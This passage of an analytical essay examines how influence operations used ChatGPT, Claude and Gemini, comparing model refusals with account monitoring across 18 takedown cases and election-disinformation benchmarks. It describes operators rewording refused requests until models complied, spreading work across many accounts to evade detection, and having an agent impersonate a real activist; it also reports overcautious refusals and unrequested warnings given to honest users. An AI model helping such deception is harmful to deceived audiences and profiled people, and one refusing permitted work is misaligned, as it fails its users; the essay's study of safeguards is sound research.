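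Lost quality is the weakest part of the defence, at least for CopyCop. The network published embarrassing mistakes, yet Recorded Future found that its stories routinely reached Categories Three and Four and had previously reached Category Five. That is further than most of the operations OpenAI has caught using ChatGPT. Some of those operators also published chatbot messages by accident, so carelessness probably explains some of CopyCop's mistakes. CopyCop also probably used models that were small even by 2025 standards, and an operator with a larger, newer open-weight model would lose less quality.

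Safeguards therefore probably hinder small commercial operators substantially, but a state agency with its own budget and engineers only slightly. The known cases do not show how many operators are in each group, because those who gave up after a ban do not appear in a second threat report, and neither do those who moved to a private model and made no mistakes.

CopyCop would allow a better test of the argument about quality. Recorded Future has followed the network since 2024, so researchers could compare articles from before and after CopyCop began hosting its own models, counting stray chatbot messages and checking how far the stories spread. If the stray messages increased but the stories spread just as far, worse text did the network little harm.

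## What operators obtained, what exposed them and which safeguard acted

CopyCop's operators run their own models, so no developer can refuse their requests or close their accounts. Operators who use ChatGPT or Claude risk refusals and account closures. The table below compares 18 influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in 2026. The first nine used ChatGPT and the last nine used Claude. "None" in the refusals column means that the developer reported no refusals, though some may have occurred.

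| Operation | Tie to a state | Main use of the model | Refusals reported | First signal disclosed | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | User associated with Chinese law enforcement | Editing status reports | Help with the smear plan | Not disclosed | Not rated |
| Fish Food | Linked to Rybar, no government body named | Comments and translation | None | Not disclosed | Three |
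| No Bell | Probably Russian, no state link shown | Opinion articles | None | Tip from Meta | Four |
| Trolling Stone | None claimed | Comments and articles | None | Not disclosed | Four |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Probably a contractor for Chinese provincial governments | Comments and comic strips | Attacks on Li Ying | Not disclosed | Two, judging by press reports |
| Tech and Tariffs | Probably Chinese, no institution identified | Comments, articles and cartoons | Part of a surveillance design | Not disclosed | One |
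| Burke Institute promotion | Very likely Russian, no government body named | Social media posts | None | Public posts, but not what drew attention to them | Three |
| Dark Clark | Russian, possible link to Politology | Internal reports and forged documents | None in press accounts | None in press accounts | Five |
| Bogus Bylines | Iranian, probably a company working for hire | Opinion articles and comments | None in press accounts | None in press accounts | Four for articles, Two for comments |
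| Radio station in Bangui | Russian state-directed, according to Anthropic | Scripts, posts and staff paperwork | Naming people as militants | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Four |
| Russian state media desks | State-owned or state-funded outlets | Translation and editing | None, but one warning | Internal detections, trigger not disclosed | Not rated |
| Iranian propaganda offices | Three state institutions | Planning documents | None | Internal investigations, trigger not disclosed | Three |
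| "Deadshot" | UAE officials, with high confidence | Reports, testimony and dossiers | None | Internal investigations, trigger not disclosed | Three |
| French agency | None found | Articles for sham news sites | None | Investigations in the region, trigger not disclosed | Two |
| Malaysian platform | None shown | Software and dossiers | Several, full and partial | Internal detections, trigger not disclosed | Two |
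| Bangladeshi program | None found | Invented news | None | Internal investigations, trigger not disclosed | Three |
| People's Mojahedin network | None, an exiled opposition group | Impersonation, profiles and posts | None | Internal investigations, trigger not disclosed | Two |
| Kenyan tweet-writer | None found | Batches of 50 tweets | None | Tip from OpenAI | One |

Trolling Stone is the only new operation here. Its users, in several countries, defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian under arrest in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. They used ChatGPT to write comments attacking the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone, which had called him an "extravagant guru", and posted them under the magazine's posts about music. OpenAI tied the operation's users in Pakistan to an actor for hire. It rated the operation at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of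 its articles.

The developers reported full or partial refusals in five of the 18 operations, and only a warning in a sixth. State backing doesn't seem to explain where the refusals occurred. The developers tied five operations to a state body or to officials and reported refusals in two of them, compared with three of the other 13.

The operations that met refusals had slightly lower ratings. The median was Category Two for the four of them that had a rating, and Category Three for the 12 operations with no reported refusal or warning. But the refusals probably had little to do with this, because most of them did not concern the material the operators were trying to spread. For example, the model refused to produce some insults aimed at Li Ying for the data centre accounts, but the accounts still had their comments about electricity prices, and almost nobody read those.

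### The four kinds of help

In 12 of the 18 operations, operators used models mainly to write or translate text. The developers report that a model refused to write a text in only two of these 12, the attacks on Li and the story naming people as militants. Even when a model wrote a great deal, the ideas could come from the operator. Anthropic concluded that the Kenyan operator had settled on the messages before using Claude, and that Claude mainly added volume and an authentic tone.

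Operators in the Takaichi case and in Dark Clark used models mainly for internal reports, and those in both Chinese operations of June 2026 also asked for them. No developer says it refused such a request. These documents helped operators satisfy their superiors but did not directly help anyone reach an audience.

Requests for help with planning documents had mixed results. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan against Takaichi, but OpenAI reports no refusal for Rybar's Africa proposals, and Anthropic reports none for the Iranian manuals. Rybar's requests might have been accepted because the operators wanted better wording rather than advice, but that doesn't explain the Iranian case, in which Claude helped design the campaigns.

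Requests for software met the most persistent resistance, but nearly all the evidence comes from a single case, the Malaysian platform, whose builders kept bargaining with Claude. Some of the refusals there concerned dossiers and wording rather than code.

### Refusals that protected particular people

In all five operations in which a model refused requests, at least one refused request targeted particular people: Takaichi, Li, the "key persons" a Chinese user wanted to watch, supposed militants in the Central African Republic, and a Malaysian opposition politician. By contrast, the developers hardly ever report that a model refused a request because readers would not know who wrote the text.

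This makes sense if the model's only information is the request. A request for an insult identifies the victim, but a request for ten comments does not mention the readers whom a fake account will deceive.

One of Anthropic's surveillance cases is a partial exception. A user whose work matched the priorities of Chinese state security was trying to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas "at a large scale". Refusing fake personas comes closer to refusing the deception itself. But another user, whom Anthropic linked to a commercial surveillance company, had Claude write posts for online personas meant to pass as supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic reports no refusal in that case, and it found a stock of more than 255 fake accounts.

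Claude did not reliably protect individuals either. The People's Mojahedin network told its shared agent, in Persian, that it was now a specific real activist, and had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style. The operators then used the agent to talk politics with the man's contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. They used nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sorted people by city, occupation and arrest history.

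Anthropic reports no refusal of any of these requests. The dangers to an Iranian whose political views end up in an opposition group's database seem at least as serious as the harm from the insults that ChatGPT refused to write about Li. The instruction to play another person may have looked like ordinary role play, but the arrest histories should have made the purpose clearer.

### Influence operators on Gemini

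Google's reports on its chatbot, Gemini, cover some of the same topics but do not fit the table, because they mostly group operators by country and give no Breakout ratings. The first, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, came out in January 2025. TechTarget reported that the research took place during 2024 and that Google defined influence operators as those who try to sway online audiences "in a deceptive, coordinated manner".

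The report covers influence operators from Iran, China and Russia. They used Gemini to do research, write messages, invent personas, translate text and get advice on reaching more people. Iranian operators accounted for about three quarters of all influence operators' activity on Gemini. This share measures use rather than success, and it includes only operators whom Google identified. Iran's share would look larger if Russian operators preferred other models or hid their location better.

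FDD's *America’s Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025) quotes Google's conclusion that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

In its January report, as quoted by the security company Anvilogic, Google stated that Gemini's safeguards "restricted content that would enhance adversary capabilities". This statement covers hackers as well as influence operators and gives no refusal rate for either group. It could be true even if Gemini translated everything the influence operators asked for, since a translation might not count as enhancing anyone's capabilities. Google described the attempts to get round the safeguards as basic and based on publicly available prompts.

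In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by the company's Threat Intelligence Group, added Saudi Arabia to the three countries. Operators from all four were producing political satire and other material, some of it for printed posters. They had improved at building software for their own work, and more of them were using AI-generated narration. Google's account of these operators does not mention refusals.

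Google also wrote that it had not identified the generated content "in the wild", meaning in public use, and that none of the attempts had produced a breakthrough. But one developer's failure to find its model's output in public is weak evidence that nobody published it. In February, OpenAI reported that the user behind the Godsin articles had asked ChatGPT to modify an image that seemed to come from Gemini, and that the image then became the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. Both companies' statements can be true, because Google may have been describing other accounts or a later period.

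The September update described productivity improvements rather than a major leap. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Iranian operators had used AI to draft narratives and to write prompts for image generators, which they used to build false personas. Google had not observed anyone successfully using interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Anthropic's report of the same month describes something close, in which the People's Mojahedin agent held live conversations with real people. Anthropic does not report that any of the activist's contacts changed their minds, so it is unclear whether the agent succeeded.

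By November, the newest issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described threat actors in general moving beyond basic prompting, towards frameworks in which several AI agents work with little supervision. Because this trend is not specific to influence operators, it does not show that they have caught up with hackers.

### What one Russian-backed site gained

None of these reports compares an operation's output with and without a model, but *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) does.

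Researchers studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and had ties to Russia and to John Mark Dougan, the man who very likely runs CopyCop. The site had been publishing for some time before it began using a commercial language model, so the researchers could compare its articles from before and after the change. They also ran a survey experiment in which people assessed articles from both periods.

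After adopting the model, DC Weekly published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The participants found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The model therefore seems to have increased the site's output without making individual articles more or less convincing.

Other changes at the site around the same time, such as to its staff or budget, could also have raised its output, which weakens the comparison. Researchers measured persuasion among people they had given an article to read, whereas people on the open web would first have to find it. The uneven view counts of the Fish Food tweets show that writing more does not guarantee readers. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

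Even so, the study suggests that routine writing can do harm. DC Weekly's gain came from news articles, which models seldom refuse to write. A safeguard that blocked every smear plan and insult could still leave an operation like this one with most of the gain the researchers measured.

### What raised suspicion and what confirmed it

In three of the 18 cases, the developer says an outside tip started its investigation. Each source had seen part of the operation that the developer could not see. Meta had seen the Facebook accounts behind No Bell, All Eyes on Wagner had invoices for the subscriptions in Bangui, and OpenAI had seen the Kenyan operation's activity on ChatGPT.

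For the other 15, outsiders know very little about what first drew attention. Anthropic credits seven discoveries to its own detections or investigations but does not disclose what triggered them. OpenAI does not name a first signal in five cases. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI apparently worked back from public posts, but outsiders do not know why it was looking at them. Press accounts of the two October operations do not identify a first signal either.

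The order of events is clearer in "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation from 2025. OpenAI writes that it detected accounts that were using its models to generate social media posts in bulk. It came across the operators' performance reviews "over the course of our investigation". So the bulk posting probably raised suspicion first, and the reviews then helped to explain it. One review listed the steps for setting up and running the operation, which closely matched the accounts' public activity.

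Neither developer states that an operator's own disclosure first drew attention to an account, though these disclosures are the most memorable evidence in the reports. The Iranian users named their employers, and the user in the Takaichi case pasted in one status report after another. An automated system could in principle search for phrases like "cyber special operations", but an investigator might also find them only after opening an account for some other reason.

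What operators reveal to a chatbot still makes an investigation far more productive once it has begun. In a case about fraudulent job applications, OpenAI observed that using AI at every step had probably made the operators more efficient but had also exposed them more. The same applies to an influence operator who uses one chatbot for plans, posts and paperwork.

Public posts mostly served as confirmation. In Trolling Stone, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and news sites published it the next day. Another user in the network had ChatGPT write a comment criticising Rolling Stone, and the published comment linked to the edited article. The link is strong evidence that two people with separate accounts were working together, which neither conversation alone would have shown.

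Matching can also show how much of an audience is fake. Sneer Review's operators posted a TikTok video that smeared Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist. OpenAI counted 220 comments that ChatGPT had written for the video, and TikTok displayed 199 under it, so most of the apparent public reaction probably came from the operators themselves. A viewer could not have known this, and TikTok would have found it harder to establish without OpenAI's records.

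Behaviour across accounts can alert a developer to an operation or confirm an existing suspicion. It works best as a first alert when the developer already knows the operator. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines that had used ChatGPT to write thousands of comments, mostly praising President Bongbong Marcos. The operators then tried several times to return, and OpenAI recognised them from technical and behavioural indicators. When an operator has never been caught, shared working hours, templates or servers may look unremarkable until something else prompts an investigator to compare them.

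### How refusals and monitoring divided the work

All 18 operations lost their accounts, but a takedown report covers only accounts that a developer found, so this can't show how many operations monitoring misses. It is more useful to compare what refusals and investigations achieved in these cases.

Refusals took effect immediately but withheld very little from operators. Claude's refusal to name people as militants was perhaps the most valuable, but the user could keep producing radio scripts.

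Account-level monitoring ended all of the operators' access, but often after they had done a lot of work, as with the French agency and the "Deadshot" user. Anthropic's argument that it can often act early seems fair for some of the nine cases, such as the French network, which had not built an audience. It does not seem fair for the Russian state media desks, which were supplying outlets that already had an audience.

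The refused requests may have helped investigators. When the user in the Takaichi case returned with a status report, OpenAI could recognise the campaign because it still had the prompt that ChatGPT had refused two weeks earlier. But OpenAI would have had the same record if ChatGPT had agreed to help, so the refusal itself would have helped only if it brought the account to an investigator's attention.

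No developer reports that this happened in any of the 18 cases. It is most plausible for the Malaysian platform, where Claude identified a dossier as material for political defamation and Anthropic found the account through its internal detections. The warning about unverified claims in the Russian state media case could have worked the same way, since Anthropic's internal detections also found those accounts.

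In the Bangui case, by contrast, Claude refused a dangerous request, but Anthropic learned of the operation from a tip. If the user made the request before the tip, the refusal did not lead Anthropic to the account before the tip did.

An alert for every refusal would probably overwhelm investigators, because honest users also get refusals. A better signal would be an account that keeps rewording a refused request until the model produces what it first refused, as the builders of the Malaysian platform did. Detecting this requires both kinds of safeguard, because the model has to identify the objectionable request and the monitoring system has to keep a record of it for when the next version looks milder.

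Google uses what it calls classifiers and in-model protections alongside account bans. It says it can use lessons from its investigations to change both the classifiers and the model itself.

Developers may rely more on this exchange if operators get better at hiding which accounts belong together. The May issue of Google's tracker describes hackers who combine several companies' AI accounts behind one service, which can hide an individual user's pattern of activity. Google suggests looking for the network traces that such services leave. The Bangladeshi operator achieved a similar effect with simpler means, by using 29 Claude accounts. Spreading requests this way can defeat detection that depends on weeks of history from one account, but a model can still refuse a forged document or a call for someone's arrest on the first message from a new account.

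## What takedown reports leave out, and direct tests of refusal

OpenAI and Anthropic can report only the operations they find, so outsiders don't know how many other operators gave up after a refusal, or how many are still using ChatGPT or Claude unnoticed.

### Two worlds with the same 15 cases

Suppose 100 operators try to use a chatbot in one year, and its developer publicly reports every operation it finds. In world A, refusals turn away 80 operators, and account-level monitoring catches 15 of the other 20. In world B, refusals turn nobody away, and monitoring catches 15 of the 100.

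| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who try the chatbot | 100 | 100 |
| Operators who leave after refusals | 80 | 0 |
| Operators who keep using it | 20 | 100 |
| Operators caught, and cases published | 15 | 15 |
| Operators still undetected | 5 | 85 |
| Share of remaining operators caught | 75% | 15% |

Someone who read the 15 case studies could not tell which world they came from. In both worlds, every published case involves an operator whom refusals failed to stop, so refusals would look useless even in world A, where they stopped most of the operators. Monitoring would look equally good in both, although it misses 85 operators in world B.

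For the same reason, developers' reports of refusals in five real operations do not establish a refusal rate of five in 18. An operator who left after one refused request may never have done enough to attract an investigation.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the developer published 30 cases the following year, the number of operators might have doubled, monitoring might have improved, or the model might have become easier to use for influence operations.

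The example leaves out two complications. The 80 operators who left in world A may have continued their work with another chatbot or an open-weight model. Real developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picks the most notable and novel ones, and critics of OpenAI's June 2026 report on data centres suspected the company of choosing a tiny operation for commercial reasons.

### The missing figures

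A reader would need to know how many suspected operators were refused, and what they did next, to tell the two scenarios apart. The case studies describe individual refusals but don't give the number of requests the operators made. A developer could publish a count of refused operators without describing any prompts, though it would have to guess which refused users were operators.

It would also help to know how many operations the developer missed. Nobody can count these directly, but outside investigations allow a rough estimate. If researchers working without OpenAI's help found 20 operations using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already banned the accounts behind five of them, its monitoring would seem to catch about a quarter of such operations. The true share would probably be lower if both groups tend to notice the same careless operators. A real estimate would require OpenAI and Anthropic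 to disclose whether they were already watching an account when a tip came in.

False bans do not appear in threat reports either, since the reports describe only bans that the developer considers correct. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* promised "careful human review" of suspensions to prevent such mistakes. But the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, nearly 7,900 a day, so a person probably did not study each one closely. If 1% of those bans were wrong, the company closed 14,500 accounts by mistake. Most would have had nothing to do with politics, but a volunteer who writes dozens of campaign posts in a second language could easily look like an influence operator.

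The last important gap in the reports is the time between an operator's first request and the ban, though published details sometimes give a minimum. The French agency's account stayed open for at least 11 weeks after its burst of near-identical articles, and the user in the Takaichi case still had access about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to help with the smear plan. These minimums do not show whether a typical operator keeps access for days or for a year.

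Developers have reasons for leaving some of this out. Anthropic writes that determined operators "continuously test our safeguards", and one of OpenAI's investigators warned against revealing exactly how the company detects people. Anthropic also presents its threat report as a way to help other developers recognise similar patterns, which a few detailed cases do better than a table of totals. That is a good reason to publish case studies but not to withhold the totals, since an operator would learn very little from the number of false bans in a year.

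Outsiders can check the public part of a case, such as the posts, their view counts and the dates of the accounts. They have to trust the developer about what the model wrote and refused, but they can send their own prompts to the same models and count the refusals.

### DisElect, an early test

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) tested refusal directly in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. They sent 13 models a set of 2,200 prompts, called DisElect, for an imaginary disinformation campaign in Britain. Half the prompts were requests for false claims about voting, such as that the date had changed. The other half were requests for false claims about 50 real members of Parliament, such as that one had misused campaign funds.

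The prompts followed the stages of an operation, asking for the opening of a news article, a profile for a social media account, a post complaining about the news and a reply agreeing with the post. The researchers did not try to get around refusals. They used another model to sort the answers into refusals, evasions, incoherent text and compliance.

Most of the models complied. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10% of the prompts in either half. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for prompts about politicians and 6.8% for prompts about voting. These averages include models from as early as 2019, which often produced gibberish instead of refusing. The newest model in the study came out in April 2024, and the study did not include Claude, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

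They also depend on what counts as a malicious prompt. According to the study's templates, 200 of the 2,200 prompts asked only for a profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a town. Another 250 concerned an MP who had supposedly approved a nuclear power station, which is a normal thing for an MP to support. So a model could comply with about a fifth of the prompts without writing anything obviously harmful.

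In a 2024 preprint of the study, Williams and colleagues wrote that they did not claim models should necessarily refuse these prompts. They doubted that refusals could ever fully prevent influence operations, and cited the argument that developers should look for patterns of misuse instead of judging single requests.

DisElect also included 50 harmless questions about policies and election details, and models that refused the malicious prompts generally refused some of these too. Models sometimes declined the harmless questions because they lacked up-to-date information, so these refusals are not always evidence of excessive caution.

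There is better evidence that the refusals were uneven. The three models that refused often were much more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the target was a woman or a Labour MP. A Conservative campaigner who got these refusals would have had good reason to call the models biased, whatever their developers intended.

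### Anthropic's election tests in 2026

Anthropic now runs a similar test before releasing its models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one.

Anthropic counts requests for campaign content as legitimate in this test. Anthropic says its rules in 2024 prohibited promoting candidates or parties, so a model that wrote a candidate's leaflet that year would have failed a similar test. The score measures how well Claude follows Anthropic's current rules, and other people may reasonably want different rules.

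Later models did about as well. Their results appear in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. Anthropic gives figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the Opus 5 card, and Anthropic gives those for Claude Mythos 5.1 in a later card:

| Model, without Anthropic's standing instructions | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | Longer conversations handled appropriately |
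|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0.33% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% |

The longer conversations are closer to how operators behave. Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios, including one about packaging invented election claims as viral content, and had a simulated user press for a little more at each turn. It ran each scenario ten times, and Opus 5 fell short in about 11 of the 120 conversations.

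A persistent operator could have a better chance of succeeding at least once than that 9% suggests. If every conversation had an independent 9% chance of going wrong, an operator who started ten would have about a 61% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because the failures may be concentrated in a few scenarios, and each extra attempt gives account-level monitoring another chance to detect the operator. Anthropic similarly writes in its April update that released models run with additional monitoring.

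A model can also reveal helpful information while refusing. In one conversation, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 refused each time but described how someone could compile one, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could make the task easier. An automatic count of refusals might have recorded the conversation as a success.

Anthropic has also run an updated version of its simulated influence campaigns on newer models. The fully trained models refused to take part, as Mythos Preview had in the earlier version. Anthropic also tested versions of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 with reduced safety training. On a campaign to lower turnout for a candidate, this version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 and that of Opus 5 scored 23.5. On a campaign to inflame social divisions, they scored 28.5 and 26.0, respectively.

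Those scores don't measure the effect on real people, because the audience was other copies of Claude. But the difference between the two versions shows that safety training can stop a capable model from carrying out an openly described campaign.

### Requests that look ordinary

The operators in the 18 cases mostly asked for posts, articles, translations and edits, and few described their purpose so clearly. A model that refuses every explicit request for a voter suppression campaign may still write a post for the same campaign if the request contains only the post's subject.

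Tests tend to miss such requests because testers label each prompt as harmful or harmless based on its wording. The request for ten tariff comments would fit neither label, because the correct response depends on who sent it. Anthropic bases its election prompts on patterns in real use, which makes them more realistic, but someone still has to label each one.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting with claims that states actually spread. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It picks out claims that could do serious harm if many people believed them, and scores models only on claims that an automated fact-check has not rated true. Each week it prompts 17 models to write social media posts promoting a sample of 50 claims.

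The researchers worded each request in four ways, from a simple instruction to write a post to a prompt that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. None of the prompts mentioned propaganda or the origin of the claim. Another model judged the posts, counting a post as compliance if it repeated the claim at full strength or exaggerated it, but not if it removed most of the harmful content. The judging model agreed with human judges on 92.3% of the answers they checked.

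As a control, the researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded criticisms of China. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Complied with state-linked claims | Complied with harmless facts | Complied with criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
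| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Opus 5 complied with about one request in eight here, compared with about 3% for the older Opus 4.8. Both models had scored 100% on Anthropic's single-prompt election test by declining every harmful prompt, so that test could not show that Opus 5 was more willing to write this kind of post.

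The models also complied in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but it weakened the claim in 35% of its answers and never exaggerated it. Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, exaggerated the claim in 62% of its answers.

Overall, models complied most often with the most direct wording of the request. An operator would therefore have had little reason to invent a cover story. This fits the published cases, in which many requests look like ordinary office work.

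Low compliance is not always a sign of good safety training. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts about nearly all the harmless facts but only 18% of the criticisms of China. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, used a filter to block 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer. Both models come from Chinese companies, and their refusals on this subject protect the Chinese government from true statements.

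InfoOps Bench also has limits. Its prompts are all in English, while many of the operators in the published cases wrote in Russian, Chinese or Persian. Some of the claims in its prompts are unverified rather than false, so an honest person who had read one in the news might want to post about it. The benchmark also doesn't cover translation, headlines or status reports. The Claude models had the lowest compliance of all those tested, yet Claude did daily translation and editing for users at Russian state media.

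### The cost of stricter refusals

The Claude models resisted more of the state-linked claims than most others, but they also complied with only 70% to 72% of the requests about harmless facts. Many of these failures were not refusals. Haiku 4.5, for example, added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judging model counted as weakening the claim. Anthropic's test found almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but it used different prompts and counted only refusals. A user who wanted a simple post about the Olympics would probably find the added advice annoying, but less so than a refusal.

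Honest users are so numerous that even a modest error rate affects many of them. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot to turn a political claim into a post, and 1,000 of them work for influence operations. A model with Haiku's results would deny about 910 operators and nearly 300,000 honest users what they wanted, or about 330 honest users for each operator. With GPT-5.6 Sol's results, the model would deny about 555 operators and about 50,000 honest users, or 90 for each operator. The share of operators is invented, and honest users often want to post something more contentious than the Olympic host city, so the real number of honest users denied could be higher.

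Some of the choices are harder than these numbers suggest. A tester asked Opus 5 to write tweets in which several fictional people react to a debate. The model declined because the tweets could serve as templates for fake grassroots support, and Anthropic describes this as an improvement. But the same request could come from a novelist or from a teacher preparing a lesson on how voters talk online. The tweets would also be close to what Fish Food's main user got from ChatGPT, so a model that accepts the request will sometimes help someone running an influence operation.

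No test can settle where the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate information should be. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trains small open-weight models to refuse manipulative political prompts, calls that boundary "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". It also warns that the filters researchers use to build and score such tests are biased, because the filters' categories were not designed for political persuasion.

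Anthropic has been trying to reduce political refusals. It tests its models on 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for opposite sides of an issue. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the time, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. The newer model also treated the two sides more equally, which addresses part of DisElect's complaint about bias. But each prompt openly asks for one side of an argument, and someone running an influence operation could ask for the same essay.

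### The cost of closer monitoring

Monitoring lets an honest user get a leaflet written, but it requires the developer to look at more of what people write. Anthropic discovered that one customer had requested opposite versions of the same story only by comparing conversations that looked harmless individually. Keeping conversations longer lets a developer find more such patterns, but it also puts more private material at risk if hackers break in or a government demands access.

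Most of the people a monitoring system flags may be innocent. In the example above, suppose the system flags all 1,000 operators and only 1% of the other 999,000 people. Investigators would then have almost 10,000 innocent people's accounts to look through, about ten for every operator. The 1% is a guess, and the published case studies do not give a figure.

Private conversations can also contain more sensitive material than public posts. An Iranian exile who pastes in documents from a state propaganda office to expose it could look much like an employee of that office to an automated system. An investigator who opened the account to check might see the names of the exile's sources. Reviews can also expose the secrets of people who never used Claude. The People's Mojahedin network gave it tens of thousands of archived messages, many presumably from such people, who could not have agreed to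 let Anthropic's staff read them.

Software such as Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation can reduce how much people have to read. But a summary can be wrong, and banning someone based only on a summary would be unfair, so a person still needs to read some of the original text.

Users know when a chatbot refuses a request, and can complain or try another one, but they may never learn that an investigator read their conversations and found them harmless. This makes mistakes in monitoring harder for the public to notice, and gives users less chance to object if a developer looks at too much.

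In its April update, Anthropic wrote that its automated filters and investigators let it concentrate on misuse "without hindering the millions of ordinary conversations happening every day". That statement addresses the worry about blocked work better than the worry about privacy, because Anthropic can read a conversation without hindering it. Anthropic could give users a better answer by publishing how many accounts its systems flag, how many of those a person reviews, and how many turn out to be innocent.
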